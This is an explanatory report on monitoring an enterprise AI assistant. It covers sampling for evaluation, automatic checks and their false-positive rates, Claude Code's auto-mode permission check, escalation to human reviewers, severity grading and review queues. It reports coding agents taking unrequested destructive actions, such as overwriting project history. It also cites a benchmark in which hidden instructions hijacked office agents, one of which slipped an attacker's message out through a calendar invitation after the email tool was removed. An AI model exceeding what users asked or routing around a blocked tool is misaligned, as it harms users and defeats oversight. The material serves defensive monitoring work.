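Adobe first tried to label nearly every question that customers asked the assistant in its marketing software. When traffic grew after the assistant's general release in June 2024, Adobe couldn't find enough people with the necessary product knowledge. *Evaluation and Incident Prevention in an Enterprise AI Assistant* (Maharaj, Arbour and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed in response, which selects a small subset of questions that resembles the whole.

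The software converts each question and answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then chooses k pairs and gives them weights so that their weighted sum is as close as possible to the sum of all N embeddings:

minimise ‖Σ w_i φ_i − Σ φ_i‖², with only k weights above zero

Here φ_i is the embedding of pair i and w_i is its weight. The method assumes that the severity of an error is a linear function of the embedding, plus random noise. If so, a subset with the right average embedding also has roughly the right average error rate.

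In Adobe's tests, 100 selected pairs gave estimates as accurate as 125 random ones, and 450 did as well as 640. This reduces the number of pairs to review by 20 to 30 per cent, which saves an expert about a day's work. Adobe says the method also finds critical problems "without missing rare but high-impact problems", but the published test doesn't show this, because it measured only the proportions of three error categories.

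The linear assumption is also less plausible for unintended actions. A correct email and one sent to the wrong mailing list may have nearly identical requests and answers, and therefore nearly identical embeddings. If the assumption is wrong, an employer can't correct the estimate by dividing by selection probabilities, as it could with a weighted random sample, because Adobe's subset has no known selection probabilities. An employer could use such a subset to see the range of employee requests, but it should estimate its incident rate from a random sample.

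### Why thumbs-down reports are not enough

Many assistants have a thumbs-down button, which costs almost nothing to operate and can reveal problems within minutes. But few people use it. In the early customer data that Maharaj and colleagues published in 2024, 76 per cent of interactions with Adobe's assistant received no feedback. About 30 per cent of the feedback came from one user, and two of the ten organisations gave none.

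Users also can't report errors they don't notice. Adobe's most severe error category includes answers that look right but are wrong. An early version of its assistant had an error rate of over 50 per cent, yet it looked much better in customer surveys and feedback sessions. Unintended actions can be just as hard to notice when the assistant's closing message is wrong.

Some users have reasons not to report problems. Dobi and colleagues point out that people rarely report harmful content they were looking for. At Pinterest, the number of confirmed reports was only weakly related to the measured share of views that went to harmful content. Similarly, an employee who persuades an assistant to open a confidential file is unlikely to report it.

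Thumbs-down reports are a sample with unknown selection probabilities. If the invented firm received 20 accurate reports a day, employees might be reporting 5 per cent of 400 incidents or 20 per cent of 100. A more visible button could double the reports without any change in the assistant. Because the firm doesn't know the reporting probability, it can't divide by it to estimate the total number of incidents.

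The reports are still worth reading because they may reveal a serious incident that a random sample would probably miss, and reviewing twenty a day takes an hour. The firm can treat reported queries as a separate stratum, review them all and draw a random sample from the rest. Each reported incident then counts once, and the firm can use the random sample to estimate how many incidents nobody reported.

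## Automatic checks on every query

A random sample can estimate the number of incidents, but it leaves most of them uncorrected. An automatic check is a rule, classifier or language model that flags queries or actions that may need attention. It can examine all 400,000 queries a day and stop an action before it takes effect. But when only one query in 1,000 leads to an incident, even a low false-positive rate can produce far more false flags than real ones.

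### Rules, classifiers and judges

The simplest checks are fixed rules, which compare a tool call with conditions written in advance. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a rule that lets the company's own coding agents reach expected internet addresses, keeps them from reaching blocked ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. For an office assistant, a rule could hold back every email addressed to more than 50 people.

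Rules take almost no compute and always return the same result for the same call. In a test for *Parallax* (2026), fixed rules blocked none of 50 legitimate actions, although by the rule of three, a test that small can't exclude a false-positive rate of 6 per cent. However, a rule can check only what the call states. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security instructions that developers had written for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. It estimated that built-in permission rules could enforce 16.6 per cent of them, and labels from human annotators suggest the true share is well below that. An instruction never to commit secrets, for instance, depends on a file's contents rather than its location. Similarly, a rule about file names can't establish whether the Lyon team received the latest draft.

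A small classifier learns from labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless texts. It is fast, but it may perform badly on material unlike those examples. In its strictest setting, the system in *Parallax* blocked 18 of the 50 legitimate actions, 14 of them because of a classifier trained on a different kind of text. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) found that Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 85 per cent of a curated set of violations and wrongly blocked 9 per cent of harmless cases. Classifiers like this one look for harmful content and do not check whether an action is permitted. In *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026), another content classifier, Qwen3Guard, allowed 72 of 80 forbidden actions.

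A language-model judge receives the request, the proposed action and the organisation's policy, and decides whether the action is allowed. Jing and colleagues tested judges on cases that differed only in the permission, such as a refund under a valid delegation and the same refund after somebody had revoked the delegation. Two of the judges agreed with security experts on all 160 test cases. On 1,215 harder access requests, Qwen3.5-27B was correct on 99.1 per cent. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B was correct on 69.4 per cent and approved 261 of the 448 forbidden requests.

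Judges can also fail to return a decision. When the researchers asked Qwen3.5-9B for a structured explanation, it gave no usable decision in 117 to 124 of the 160 cases. The test system blocked all of these, so the broken check would have looked strict on a dashboard that counted blocks. Forcing the output into a fixed format fixed this, but the model still made wrong decisions.

### Before the action, just after it or overnight

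| When the check runs | What it can prevent | Delay for the employee |
|---|---|---|
| Before the action | the action itself | under 0.1 seconds to several seconds per action |
| Just after it | lasting harm, if the action is reversible | none |
| In a later batch | repeats of the same error | none |

The delay depends on the type of check. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a classifier-style check in production use, took less than 100 milliseconds on nine calls in ten. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge on coding agents. The judge took a median of 3.2 seconds per command, and more than 6.4 seconds on one command in 20. An employee would hardly notice one such pause before an email goes out, but a query with ten checked actions would take about half a minute longer. A false flag also causes more trouble before an action than after it, because it interrupts legitimate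 work.

Checking an action before it runs may not reveal what it will do. Wu and colleagues give the example of a standard command for rebuilding a program. In one project it deletes only temporary files, and in another it deletes the source code, because a separate file in the project determines what it removes. They therefore ran each command in an isolated copy of the project, recorded what changed and gave the judge a short report. The system kept the result if the judge approved it and otherwise restored the earlier state.

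The test paired each of 102 dangerous tasks with a harmless twin that had the same request and command. A judge that read only the conversation let harm through in 17.6 per cent of the dangerous tasks and blocked 61.8 per cent of the harmless twins. With the report, those figures fell to 7.8 and 1.0 per cent. An employer can't send an email as a trial, but its software can look up how many people are on a mailing list before sending. A tool call that names the "Lyon" list looks the same whether the list has six members or 400, so the check should receive the number.

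Checks that run just after an action suit changes that are easy to undo, such as moving a meeting. One system in the same tests showed the coding agent a summary of its changes after each command and let it reverse them. Harm remained in 35.3 per cent of the dangerous tasks, partly because the agent had to recognise its own mistakes. These checks also cannot recall a password or salary sheet that the assistant has already sent.

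A batch check, such as one that runs nightly, can use a slower model and compare queries. It might find that 400 announcements from one template went to the same wrong mailing list, a pattern that can't be detected from any single query. But by then the firm has had a full day of incidents.

### Why most flags are false

Suppose the invented firm's check has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. In the pilot, it produces about 16 flags a day, which one person can read in 50 minutes. At full volume, it flags 360 of the day's 400 incidents and 3,996 of the 399,600 harmless queries, or 4,356 in total. Only 8 per cent of these flags are real incidents, the same share as in the pilot, but the number of false flags rises from 15 a day to about 4,000.

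Bayes' rule gives the precision, the share of flags that are real incidents, from the sensitivity s, the false-positive rate f and the incident rate r:

precision = (s × r) / (s × r + f × (1 − r))

The result here is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999), or 8.3 per cent. People tend to expect a much higher figure from a check that is "90 per cent accurate" because they overlook how rare incidents are, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

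In computer security, the argument goes back to Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). An expanded version from 2000, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, uses the example of a small computer network with a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. Even if a detector recognised every intrusion and raised a false alarm for only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits the usefulness of such a system more than the detection rate does, and the same is true of the invented firm's check.

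| Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Real flags a day | False flags a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 360 | 3,996 | 8% |
| 100% | 1% | 400 | 3,996 | 9% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 360 | 400 | 47% |
| 70% | 0.1% | 280 | 400 | 41% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 360 | 40 | 90% |

Making the check perfectly sensitive raises its precision by less than one percentage point, whereas cutting false positives by 90 per cent raises it to 47 per cent. OpenAI accepted somewhat lower sensitivity in its automatic code reviewer to gain precision, because people bypass a tool that raises too many false alarms. This choice is harder when the harm is permanent. Moving from the first row of the table to the fourth removes 3,600 false flags a day but misses 80 more incidents, some of which could be serious.

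Real checks have the same problem. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested how well language models find false citations in research papers. If 2 per cent of citations were false, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flagged would be correct citations flagged by mistake. In *StepShield* (2026), a language-model judge detected 95.4 per cent of agent runs that broke the rules and wrongly flagged 5.6 per cent of the others. About 8 per cent of the test runs broke the rules, so 60 per cent of the judge's flags were correct. If only one query in 1,000 involved an incident, 1.7 per cent of the same judge's flags would be correct, and it would flag nearly 23,000 queries a day at the invented firm. A pattern-matching check in the same study wrongly flagged 78 per cent of harmless runs, which would be more than 300,000 queries a day at the firm.

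A firm can raise precision by checking only the kinds of query in which incidents are more common. In the earlier example, 20,000 of the firm's daily queries change, send or delete something, and these cause 380 of the 400 incidents. A check on these queries alone would produce 342 real flags and about 196 false ones, a precision of 64 per cent. This assumes the false-positive rate stays at 1 per cent, which is optimistic, because harmless actions probably resemble incidents more closely than simple answers do.

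*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured the effect of this resemblance. When 2 per cent of runs were hijacked, one detector's precision was 11.7 per cent if the rest were ordinary harmless runs, but only 3.9 per cent if they were harmless runs that looked suspicious. An employer should therefore measure the false-positive rate on the kind of traffic the check will examine.

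### Adding a second stage

A second check can examine just the queries the first one flagged. Because it handles about 1 per cent of traffic, it can be slower and more thorough. Suppose it keeps 95 per cent of the correct flags and 5 per cent of the false ones.

| Invented firm, per day | Real flags | False flags | Precision | Incidents missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 360 | 3,996 | 8% | 40 |
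| After the second stage | 342 | 200 | 63% | 58 |

Reviewers now receive about 542 flags a day instead of 4,356, and overall sensitivity falls from 90 to 85.5 per cent (0.90 × 0.95). The share of these flags that are real incidents is easiest to calculate with odds. Each stage multiplies the odds that a query is an incident by the share of incidents it keeps, divided by the share of harmless queries it keeps. The odds start at 1 to 999. The first stage multiplies them by 90 (0.90/0.01) and the second by 19 (0.95/0.05), which brings them to about 1.7 to 1, or 63 per cent.

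The second stage achieves this only if it clears 95 per cent of the harmless queries that the first stage flags, which are not typical harmless queries. Suppose a personnel officer emails a salary sheet to the firm's outside payroll company every month, as the job requires. The first check flags the email because it contains salaries and goes to an external address, and the second is likely to flag it for the same reasons. If the second stage kept 25 per cent of the false flags instead of 5 per cent, about 1,340 flags would remain and precision would be 26 per cent. If it made the same decisions as the first, it would remove no flags.

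The firm should therefore measure the second stage's error rate on the first stage's false flags, not on ordinary traffic. Shared mistakes also limit the benefit of running both checks on every query and acting when either flags it. Together, the checks would miss only 0.5 per cent of incidents, or two a day, if their errors were independent, but 40 a day if the second missed everything the first did.

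The second stage can make different mistakes from the first if it is given different information. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, a judge that read only the command let harm through in 44.1 per cent of the dangerous tasks. Reading the whole conversation reduced this to 17.6 per cent, but the judge blocked even more of the harmless twins. A judge that read only the command and the report of its effects let harm through in 1.0 per cent of the dangerous tasks and blocked none of the twins. For the salary email, the second stage could look up whether the recipient is the firm's registered payroll company.

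How the stages are combined also affects which errors they make. Jing and colleagues tried requiring two reviewers to approve an action in turn. The second reviewer prevented one wrong approval but rejected 171 legitimate requests that the first had allowed. A second stage that can only clear existing flags can't add false ones, although it can clear a real incident by mistake.

### Error rates of a deployed check

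Anthropic has published error rates for auto mode, a feature of Claude Code that approves or blocks actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, fixed rules first allow edits inside the project folder and tools that can't change anything, such as those for searching and reading files. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, examines the remaining actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which could bias its decision.

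The model first gives a quick yes-or-no verdict, with instructions to block if in doubt. If the verdict is to block, it examines the same material again and reasons step by step. Anthropic measured false positives on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and misses on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted.

| Auto mode | False positives (10,000 tool calls) | Dangerous actions missed (52 cases) |
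|---|---|---|
| Quick verdict only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage thus kept about 5 per cent of the false flags and 89 per cent of the real ones, which is close to the assumptions for the invented firm. It could do this with the same model and material because the first stage was deliberately overcautious. Sharing material with the first stage probably did more harm to its sensitivity. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it treated a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

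The 17 per cent miss rate is uncertain because it represents only about nine of 52 cases, and the 95 per cent range is roughly 8 to 30 per cent. The 52 cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or something had flagged it afterwards, so the test excludes errors that nobody noticed. A check may well perform worse on those.

At these rates, the invented firm would get 332 correct flags and about 1,600 false ones a day, a precision of 17 per cent. But the published rates are per tool call, not per query. If each query contained ten calls that went to the model, and the model's errors were independent, about 3.9 per cent of harmless queries, or 15,700 a day, would have at least one false block. In Claude Code, a false block usually leads only to a retry, because the agent receives the reason for the block and looks for another way to do the task.

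Sensitivity varies even more with the kind of error. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later test in which the check blocked 937 of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands, or 89 per cent. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the check on requests with a clear aim but an unclear scope. Across 253 actions that changed something, the check missed 81 per cent of those it should have blocked. More than a third of the 253 were edits inside the project folder, which the fixed rules allowed without sending them to the model. Among the actions that the model did examine, the check still missed 70.3 per cent of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9 per cent of the harmless ones.

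Ji and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases and say their result does not contradict Anthropic's. But employees often write vague requests, such as "Tidy up my calendar", which doesn't specify which meetings the assistant may delete. At the invented firm, a miss rate of 11 per cent would leave 44 incidents a day unflagged, and 81 per cent would leave 324. A supplier's figure is therefore a poor substitute for a test on the employer's own incidents.

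Results from daily use are harder to interpret. Anthropic had a model grade coding sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 2.4 per cent of auto mode sessions and 6.3 per cent of sessions in which users approved actions themselves. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic also sells the product, so it has an interest in the result.

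About 10 per cent of sessions at Gusto, a business software company, included a block. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, presents this as evidence that the check is useful, but it could equally be evidence of false alarms. *Persona Guardrail* points out that block rates are not error rates, which can be measured only on cases whose correct label somebody has established independently.

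### What full coverage costs

The daily cost of a language-model check on N queries is

N × (tokens read × price per token read + tokens written × price per token written)

Suppose the invented firm's check reads 5,000 tokens per query and writes 200, at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. Checking each query then costs 0.6 cents, or $2,400 a day for all 400,000 queries. Reading accounts for $2,000 of that, so shortening the material the check reads would save more than shortening its verdict.

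Measured costs are similar. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, cost 1.9 cents per coding task. At that price, the invented firm would pay $7,600 a day to check every query, or $380 to check only the 20,000 queries with actions. A check on a short office query should cost less, because a coding task usually involves several commands.

Reviewers cost more than software here, and they spend most of their time on false flags. At three minutes each, reading 4,356 flags takes 218 hours a day, or about $8,700 at an assumed $40 an hour. A second stage at 1.9 cents per flagged query would add $83 a day and reduce the reading to 27 hours, or about $1,100. A cheap check can therefore cost more overall than an expensive one if it produces many more false positives. According to Vorwerck, an engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, built a check that approved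 90 per cent of a coding agent's actions and sent the rest to a person. Sending a tenth to a person can work for a small team, but at the invented firm it would mean reviewing 40,000 queries a day.

### Checking everything or taking a sample

Splunk, which sells monitoring software, argues that employers should check every query instead of a sample. Writing on its behalf in *The Tokenomics of Trust*, Lacey says that many teams evaluate 10 per cent of their traffic or less because judging answers with a large model costs nearly as much as running the assistant. The costliest failures, such as an agent repeating its own work for ten minutes, are rare, so a sample will usually miss them. According to Lacey, Splunk's small scoring models cost about 97 per cent less than large ones, so a customer can afford to check every query and block bad results immediately.

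The argument holds for individual incidents. A 10 per cent sample misses nine serious incidents in ten, and reviewers read about the tenth only after it has happened. Only a check on every query can stop a salary sheet before it reaches the wrong inboxes. Some of the examples don't need a model, though. A fixed limit on running time or spending would stop the agent that repeats its work.

Lacey also claims that a 10 per cent sample is too noisy to reveal trends, which is wrong at this scale. If people reviewed 40,000 of the invented firm's queries a day, they would find about 40 incidents, and the 95 per cent range for the firm's daily total of incidents would be roughly 290 to 540. They would probably notice on the same day if incidents doubled. However, the firm can't afford that many human reviews.

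A count of flags has little random noise because it covers all traffic, but it can be consistently wrong. If the false-positive rate rose from 1 to 1.1 per cent, perhaps because employees started using a new template, the check would produce 400 more flags a day even though nothing had gone wrong. If the assistant began making a kind of mistake the check doesn't recognise, the count would stay the same while incidents increased. The correction for labelling errors described for samples requires known error rates, which can't be worked out from the check's own results.

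People have to read a random sample of unflagged queries to find out what the check misses. At the invented firm, about 395,600 queries a day are unflagged, and 40 of them are incidents. Reviewers who read 4,000 of them a day find 0.4 incidents a day on average, and on two days out of three they find none. After 30 days and 120,000 reviews, they would have found about 12. The 95 per cent range for missed incidents would then be 20 to 69 a day, which puts the check's sensitivity between 84 and 95 per cent if the firm has also confirmed the 360 real flags.

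The firm could learn more quickly by running the check on incidents it has invented or collected, as Anthropic did with its 1,053 commands. This gives a precise figure for the kinds of error somebody thought to include. A random sample can also reveal other kinds of error.

The two methods work best together. With the two-stage check and 4,000 reviews a day, the firm could read all 542 remaining flags and a random 400 of the 3,814 queries that the second stage cleared. Incidents are nearly five times as common among the cleared queries as in ordinary traffic, so these 400 reviews would find about two of the 18 incidents that the second stage wrongly cleared. The other 3,058 reviews could go to queries that neither stage flagged. These would take 150 hours a day and normally find one incident every three days. But if a model update caused 1,000 incidents a day of a kind that the check can't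 recognise, the number of flags would not change, while these reviews would find about eight incidents on the first day.

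## Escalating exceptions to human reviewers

The invented firm's two-stage check leaves about 542 flags a day, of which 342 are real incidents. Somebody has to decide what to do about each flag. Escalation means passing a flagged query or proposed action to a person with the authority to make that decision.

### The path of an exception

Suppose the assistant attaches a salary sheet to the Lyon team's draft and addresses the email to the 400-member mailing list instead of the team's six members. The next steps depend on whether a check runs before or after the email goes out.

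| Step | Check before sending | Check after sending |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | a rule finds salary data and 400 recipients | a classifier flags the sent email |
| Severity grade | large, permanent harm if sent | large harm, already under way |
| Hold or release | software holds the email | too late to hold it, but software can block forwarding |
| Assignment | the employee, then the personnel department | the personnel department and the data protection officer |
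| Decision | send a corrected email to six people | confirm a serious incident |
| Repair | none | remove the email from inboxes and find out who opened it |
| Notice | the employee | the employee, the recipients and everyone on the salary sheet |
| Correction of the cause | rename the list and restrict access to the file | the same |

An automatic check, a user's report or a random review can trigger an escalation, and so can repeated blocked actions, even if none is serious on its own. According to Anthropic, Claude Code, a coding assistant in which an automatic check replaces users' approvals, stops and asks the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. If nobody is there to ask, it ends the task.

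Who should decide depends on the question. The employee who asked knows which people "the Lyon team" meant, but only the personnel department can decide who may see salaries. The employee's manager is a poor choice of reviewer when the query concerns sick leave or a complaint.

Repairing one record doesn't prevent the next incident. *Raising the bar with AI Assistant in Adobe Experience Platform* (Krishnan and Maharaj, 2025) describes how experts at Adobe trace an error in the company's assistant to its source, such as a missing document, faulty retrieval or an invention by the model, and engineers then fix it. Every quarter, Adobe also sets aside a batch of labelled real queries that developers can't use when building new features. A new version must do at least as well on these queries as the live one. An employer could add its confirmed incidents to such a test so that an update doesn't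 bring back an old error.

A correction can also cause new errors. Adobe's assistant had given many convincing but wrong answers to questions outside its subject, and Adobe added a classifier to reject such questions. The classifier also rejected some legitimate questions, so Adobe gave users a button to override it (Maharaj et al., 2024).

### Approval before an action or review afterwards

Approval can prevent harm, but it delays every correct action along with the wrong ones. Review afterwards delays nobody, but it may come too late. Asking for approval is worthwhile when

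p × d × H > C

Here p is the probability that the action is wrong, d is the share of wrong actions that the approver recognises, C is the cost of asking, and H is the cost of discovering the error later instead of stopping it.

In the earlier example, one in 50 of the invented firm's queries that involve actions goes wrong. If each review takes three minutes and the employee loses another 12 minutes waiting, C is a quarter of an hour. If approvers recognise 70 per cent of errors, H has to exceed 0.25/(0.02 × 0.7), or about 18 hours, for review to be justified. A duplicate meeting, which takes half an hour to correct, does not justify the delay. Sending a salary sheet to 400 inboxes does justify it, as do many payments, emails to outside addresses, deletions without a backup and new access rights.

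About 63 per cent of the actions that the two-stage check flags are real incidents, so p is 0.63 for a flagged action and H only has to exceed about 34 minutes to justify a hold. The firm could therefore hold most flagged actions but let most unflagged ones proceed. A wrong transfer is easy to reverse until payroll uses it, so the firm might require approval on the day of the payroll run and, on other days, review transfers after they go through.

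Claude Code applies a similar distinction. By default, its check has more than 20 rules for blocking actions such as mass deletion, sending internal data outside, disabling logs and changing other people's work. The agent may edit files inside the project without asking, because version control keeps earlier copies. Anthropic has since added a category of actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, that the check is designed never to approve. To take such an action, a user must run it personally or leave the automatic mode.

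Approving all 20,000 queries with actions would take the invented firm 1,000 hours a day, or 125 full-time reviewers. The firm could ask the employees themselves to approve these actions, but people who approve many requests tend to stop reading them. The firm also needs a rule for requests that nobody answers. Cancelling the action after a fixed time is safer than letting it proceed, as long as the employee learns of the cancellation.

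### Grading severity

A severity grade determines whether software holds an action and how soon a person looks at it. Adobe grades answers by whether users can recognise and recover from an error:

| Adobe's level | What the user experiences | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Severity 0 | the answer looks right but is wrong | loss of trust |
| Severity 1 | the answer looks wrong, and rephrasing doesn't help | frustration |
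| Severity 2 | the answer looks wrong, but rephrasing helps | annoyance |

These definitions leave room for disagreement, because an expert may see through an answer that convinces a beginner. Maharaj and colleagues therefore replaced the single judgement with a decision tree. Annotators answer a series of narrower questions whose answers determine the grade, and experts settle disagreements.

Adobe wants to bring severity 0 errors below 5 per cent. If that means 5 per cent of all answers, it would allow up to 20,000 convincing wrong answers a day at the invented firm's full volume. The same target allowed far fewer errors at Adobe, where users were asking only thousands of questions a month in 2025.

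Adobe asks whether the user can notice the error. This question is also useful for actions, because the assistant's closing message may hide what it did. But a noticeable error can still be serious. The employee might see the mistake in the Lyon email within a minute, but by then recipients may have already opened the salary sheet.

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades an agent by the worst action it completed. The grade depends first on whether the action gave somebody new access, then on whether it affected other people, and finally on whether anyone can undo it.

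| Level | Definition | Example of an error at the invented firm |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | no harmful effect | none |
| L1 | a control blocks the attempt | software stops a misdirected email |
| L2 | reversible, affects only the user | a duplicate entry in the employee's own calendar |
| L3 | irreversible, affects only the user | deletion of the employee's only copy of a draft |
| L4 | affects another person, an outside address or shared data | an email to the wrong mailing list |
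| L5 | gives somebody new access | sharing a personnel folder |
| L6 | a chain of harmful actions of rising severity | sending a file outside the firm, then deleting the record |

Owiredu-Ashley tested the scale on 410 runs in a simulated office with email, a calendar and shared files, where hidden instructions were meant to make agents misbehave. A fixed program graded each run using the attacker's goal and a table of what each tool does. Three language models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, then graded 188 of the runs from a plain description. Their grades matched the program's in 86 to 97 per cent of cases and were slightly too high on average.

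However, all three models graded every L6 chain as L4. There were only three, all produced by the same small model, GPT-4o mini, and a judge that recognised 60 per cent of chains would still miss all three about 6 per cent of the time. The definition may also partly explain the result. It requires severity to rise from step to step, but the program's table rates emailing an outside address as L4 and deleting an email as L3. A judge that applied the definition literally would therefore grade an outside email followed by a deletion as L4.

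Deleting the record after sending a file still deserves a higher grade, because it makes the first action harder to discover. An employer can write a fixed rule for that sequence instead of relying on a model to recognise it. Rules should also cover every tool with the same effect. When Owiredu-Ashley removed the email tool, the benchmark's own measure of successful attacks fell from 40 per cent to zero. But in one of the 55 runs, the agent sent the attacker's message to the outside address in a calendar invitation.

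An employer needs to change the scale before using it to rank cases. It puts moving a colleague's meeting, which is easy to reverse, at L4, above permanently deleting an employee's only draft. A lunch invitation sent to the wrong colleague and a salary sheet sent to 400 people would both be L4. The employer should therefore also consider how many people the action affects and how sensitive the data is.

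Some harm appears only when cases are considered together. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tests a set of escalation rules on several incidents, including a series of deepfakes and a case of psychological harm. In both, individual interactions fell below the threshold, but the rules led to escalation when the researchers assessed them as a group. The invented firm could likewise give 400 misdirected announcements from one template a higher grade than any one of them alone. The rules also had difficulty with a security flaw that had so far done little harm but could have done a great deal. An assistant's email that happened to bounce could similarly have been a serious incident, and its grade should reflect that.

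### Which cases to review first

Ranking flags by how likely they are to be errors seems natural, but a reviewer can do little about some errors. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose ranking cases by

review value = r × c × h / q

where r is the estimated risk that the case is wrong, c is how readily a reviewer can correct it, h is the impact of the error and q is the cost of the review.

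Suppose the invented firm's software estimates a 90 per cent chance that an email has already disclosed salaries, and a 50 per cent chance that a transfer due to reach payroll tonight names the wrong person. On a scale of 1 to 3, the impacts are 3 and 2. The disclosure cannot be undone, so c is 0.1 for the email, compared with 1 for the transfer. If both reviews take equally long, the email scores 0.27 and the transfer 1.0, so the transfer comes first, although it is less likely to be wrong and would do less harm.

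Park and colleagues tested this idea on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims. Half contained planted errors, such as a wrong number or an exaggerated conclusion. The simulated reviewer could examine 144 answers, or 20 per cent.

| Result with 144 reviews | Ranked by risk | Ranked by review value |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers left unreviewed | 60.5% | 60.0% |
| Wrong answers left after possible repairs | 88.1% | 71.6% |
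| Repairable errors among those reviewed | about 43 | about 102 |
| Severity-weighted errors left unreviewed | 54.9% | 66.8% |

The two rankings found almost the same number of errors. With 360 wrong answers and only 144 reviews, at least 60 per cent of the errors had to remain unreviewed, so neither ranking could have found many more. Ranking by review value mainly replaced errors the reviewer couldn't fix with ones the reviewer could, but it also left more of the severe errors unread.

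The result depends heavily on the values for c, which Park and colleagues chose by hand for each type of error. They used no human reviewers and counted an error as repairable if the correct answer followed mechanically from the evidence. When they raised the two components of c by 0.2, ranking by review value left 88.8 per cent of wrong answers unrepaired, slightly worse than ranking by risk. In another test with the same risk scores, leaving out h increased the number of repairs, because h moves severe errors up the ranking even when nobody can repair them.

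An employer also has to do more than repair mistakes. Even if nobody can retract the salary email, somebody has to stop people forwarding it and tell those affected. The hypothetical firm should therefore send possible serious incidents straight to a person and rank the rest by review value. With about four serious incidents a day, this would take little of the reviewers' time unless the rule raised many false alarms.

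### How long cases wait

If each case takes three minutes, one reviewer can handle 160 in an eight-hour day and four can handle 640. With 542 flags a day, the four are busy about 85 per cent of the time. If flags rise by 20 per cent to 650, ten more cases arrive each day than the reviewers can handle. After a month, about 300 cases are waiting, which is roughly half a day's work for the team, and a manager could easily overlook such slow growth.

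Cases start to wait long before the reviewers reach full capacity, because flags arrive irregularly. A reviewer who has nothing to do at ten o'clock can't use those minutes on five flags that arrive together at eleven. If arrivals are random and review times vary widely around an average of s minutes, a single reviewer's cases wait on average

s × u/(1 − u)

minutes, where u is the share of time the reviewer is busy. As u approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and the wait grows without limit. A similar formula, known as Erlang C, applies to a team that shares one queue.

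| Flags a day for four reviewers | Time busy | Average wait, shared queue | Average wait, four separate queues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | 50% | 0.3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 542 | 85% | 3 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 608 | 95% | 13 minutes | 57 minutes |
| 634 | 99% | 73 minutes | about 5 hours |

Increasing the number of flags by 12 per cent, from 542 to 608, makes the average wait in the shared queue about four times as long. Sending each case to a specialist creates separate queues, which are slower because one reviewer may be idle while another has a backlog. The firm could let any reviewer handle ordinary flags and reserve the specialists for questions such as who may see salaries.

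These figures assume that all the flags arrive while reviewers are working. If the 542 flags instead arrive evenly over 24 hours and all four reviewers work the same eight-hour shift, about 360 are waiting in the morning, and the team needs more than six hours to catch up. Staggered shifts would reduce the longest waits. Keeping four reviewers on duty seven days a week would require five or six employees.

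Bursts of flags cause larger backlogs than ordinary variation does. Suppose a faulty template adds 400 flags in one day. The reviewers can normally handle only 98 more cases a day than they receive, so they need about four days to clear the burst. If the software groups flags by shared features such as template, tool, recipient list and model version, one reviewer can read 20 of the 400 in an hour and decide how to handle the whole group.

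Even if all 20 are errors, up to about 14 per cent of the group could still be correct, by the same reasoning as for a clean pilot. So before reversing everything, the reviewer should look for a feature that separates the correct cases from the wrong ones, or choose a remedy that does not harm the correct ones, such as a short correction email.

Grouping also saves time on repairs, which take half an hour each, ten times as long as decisions. When errors share a cause, an engineer may be able to reverse hundreds of changes with one script.

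### What reviewers miss

People often overlook things they rarely encounter. Psychologists have studied this mainly with pictures. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), participants searched for targets that appeared in half of the images or in only a few. In a later demonstration, Wolfe gave the example of 20 X-rays of bags containing weapons, mixed into a pile of either 40 or 1,000 X-rays (WBUR, 2011).

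Professionals also miss rare targets. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* reports an experiment by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, who added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 images in a single session. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game with even rarer targets. Players looked for illegal items, some of which appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time.

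| Task | Missed when targets were common | Missed when targets were rare |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory search, 2005 | 7% (targets in 50% of images) | 30% (targets in 1%) |
| Wolfe's example of X-rayed bags | about 4 of 20 (50%) | 8 or 9 of 20 (2%) |
| Mammograms | 12% (50%) | 30% (normal hospital work) |
| Game with illegal items | 8% (each item in over 1%) | 73% (each item in under 0.15%) |

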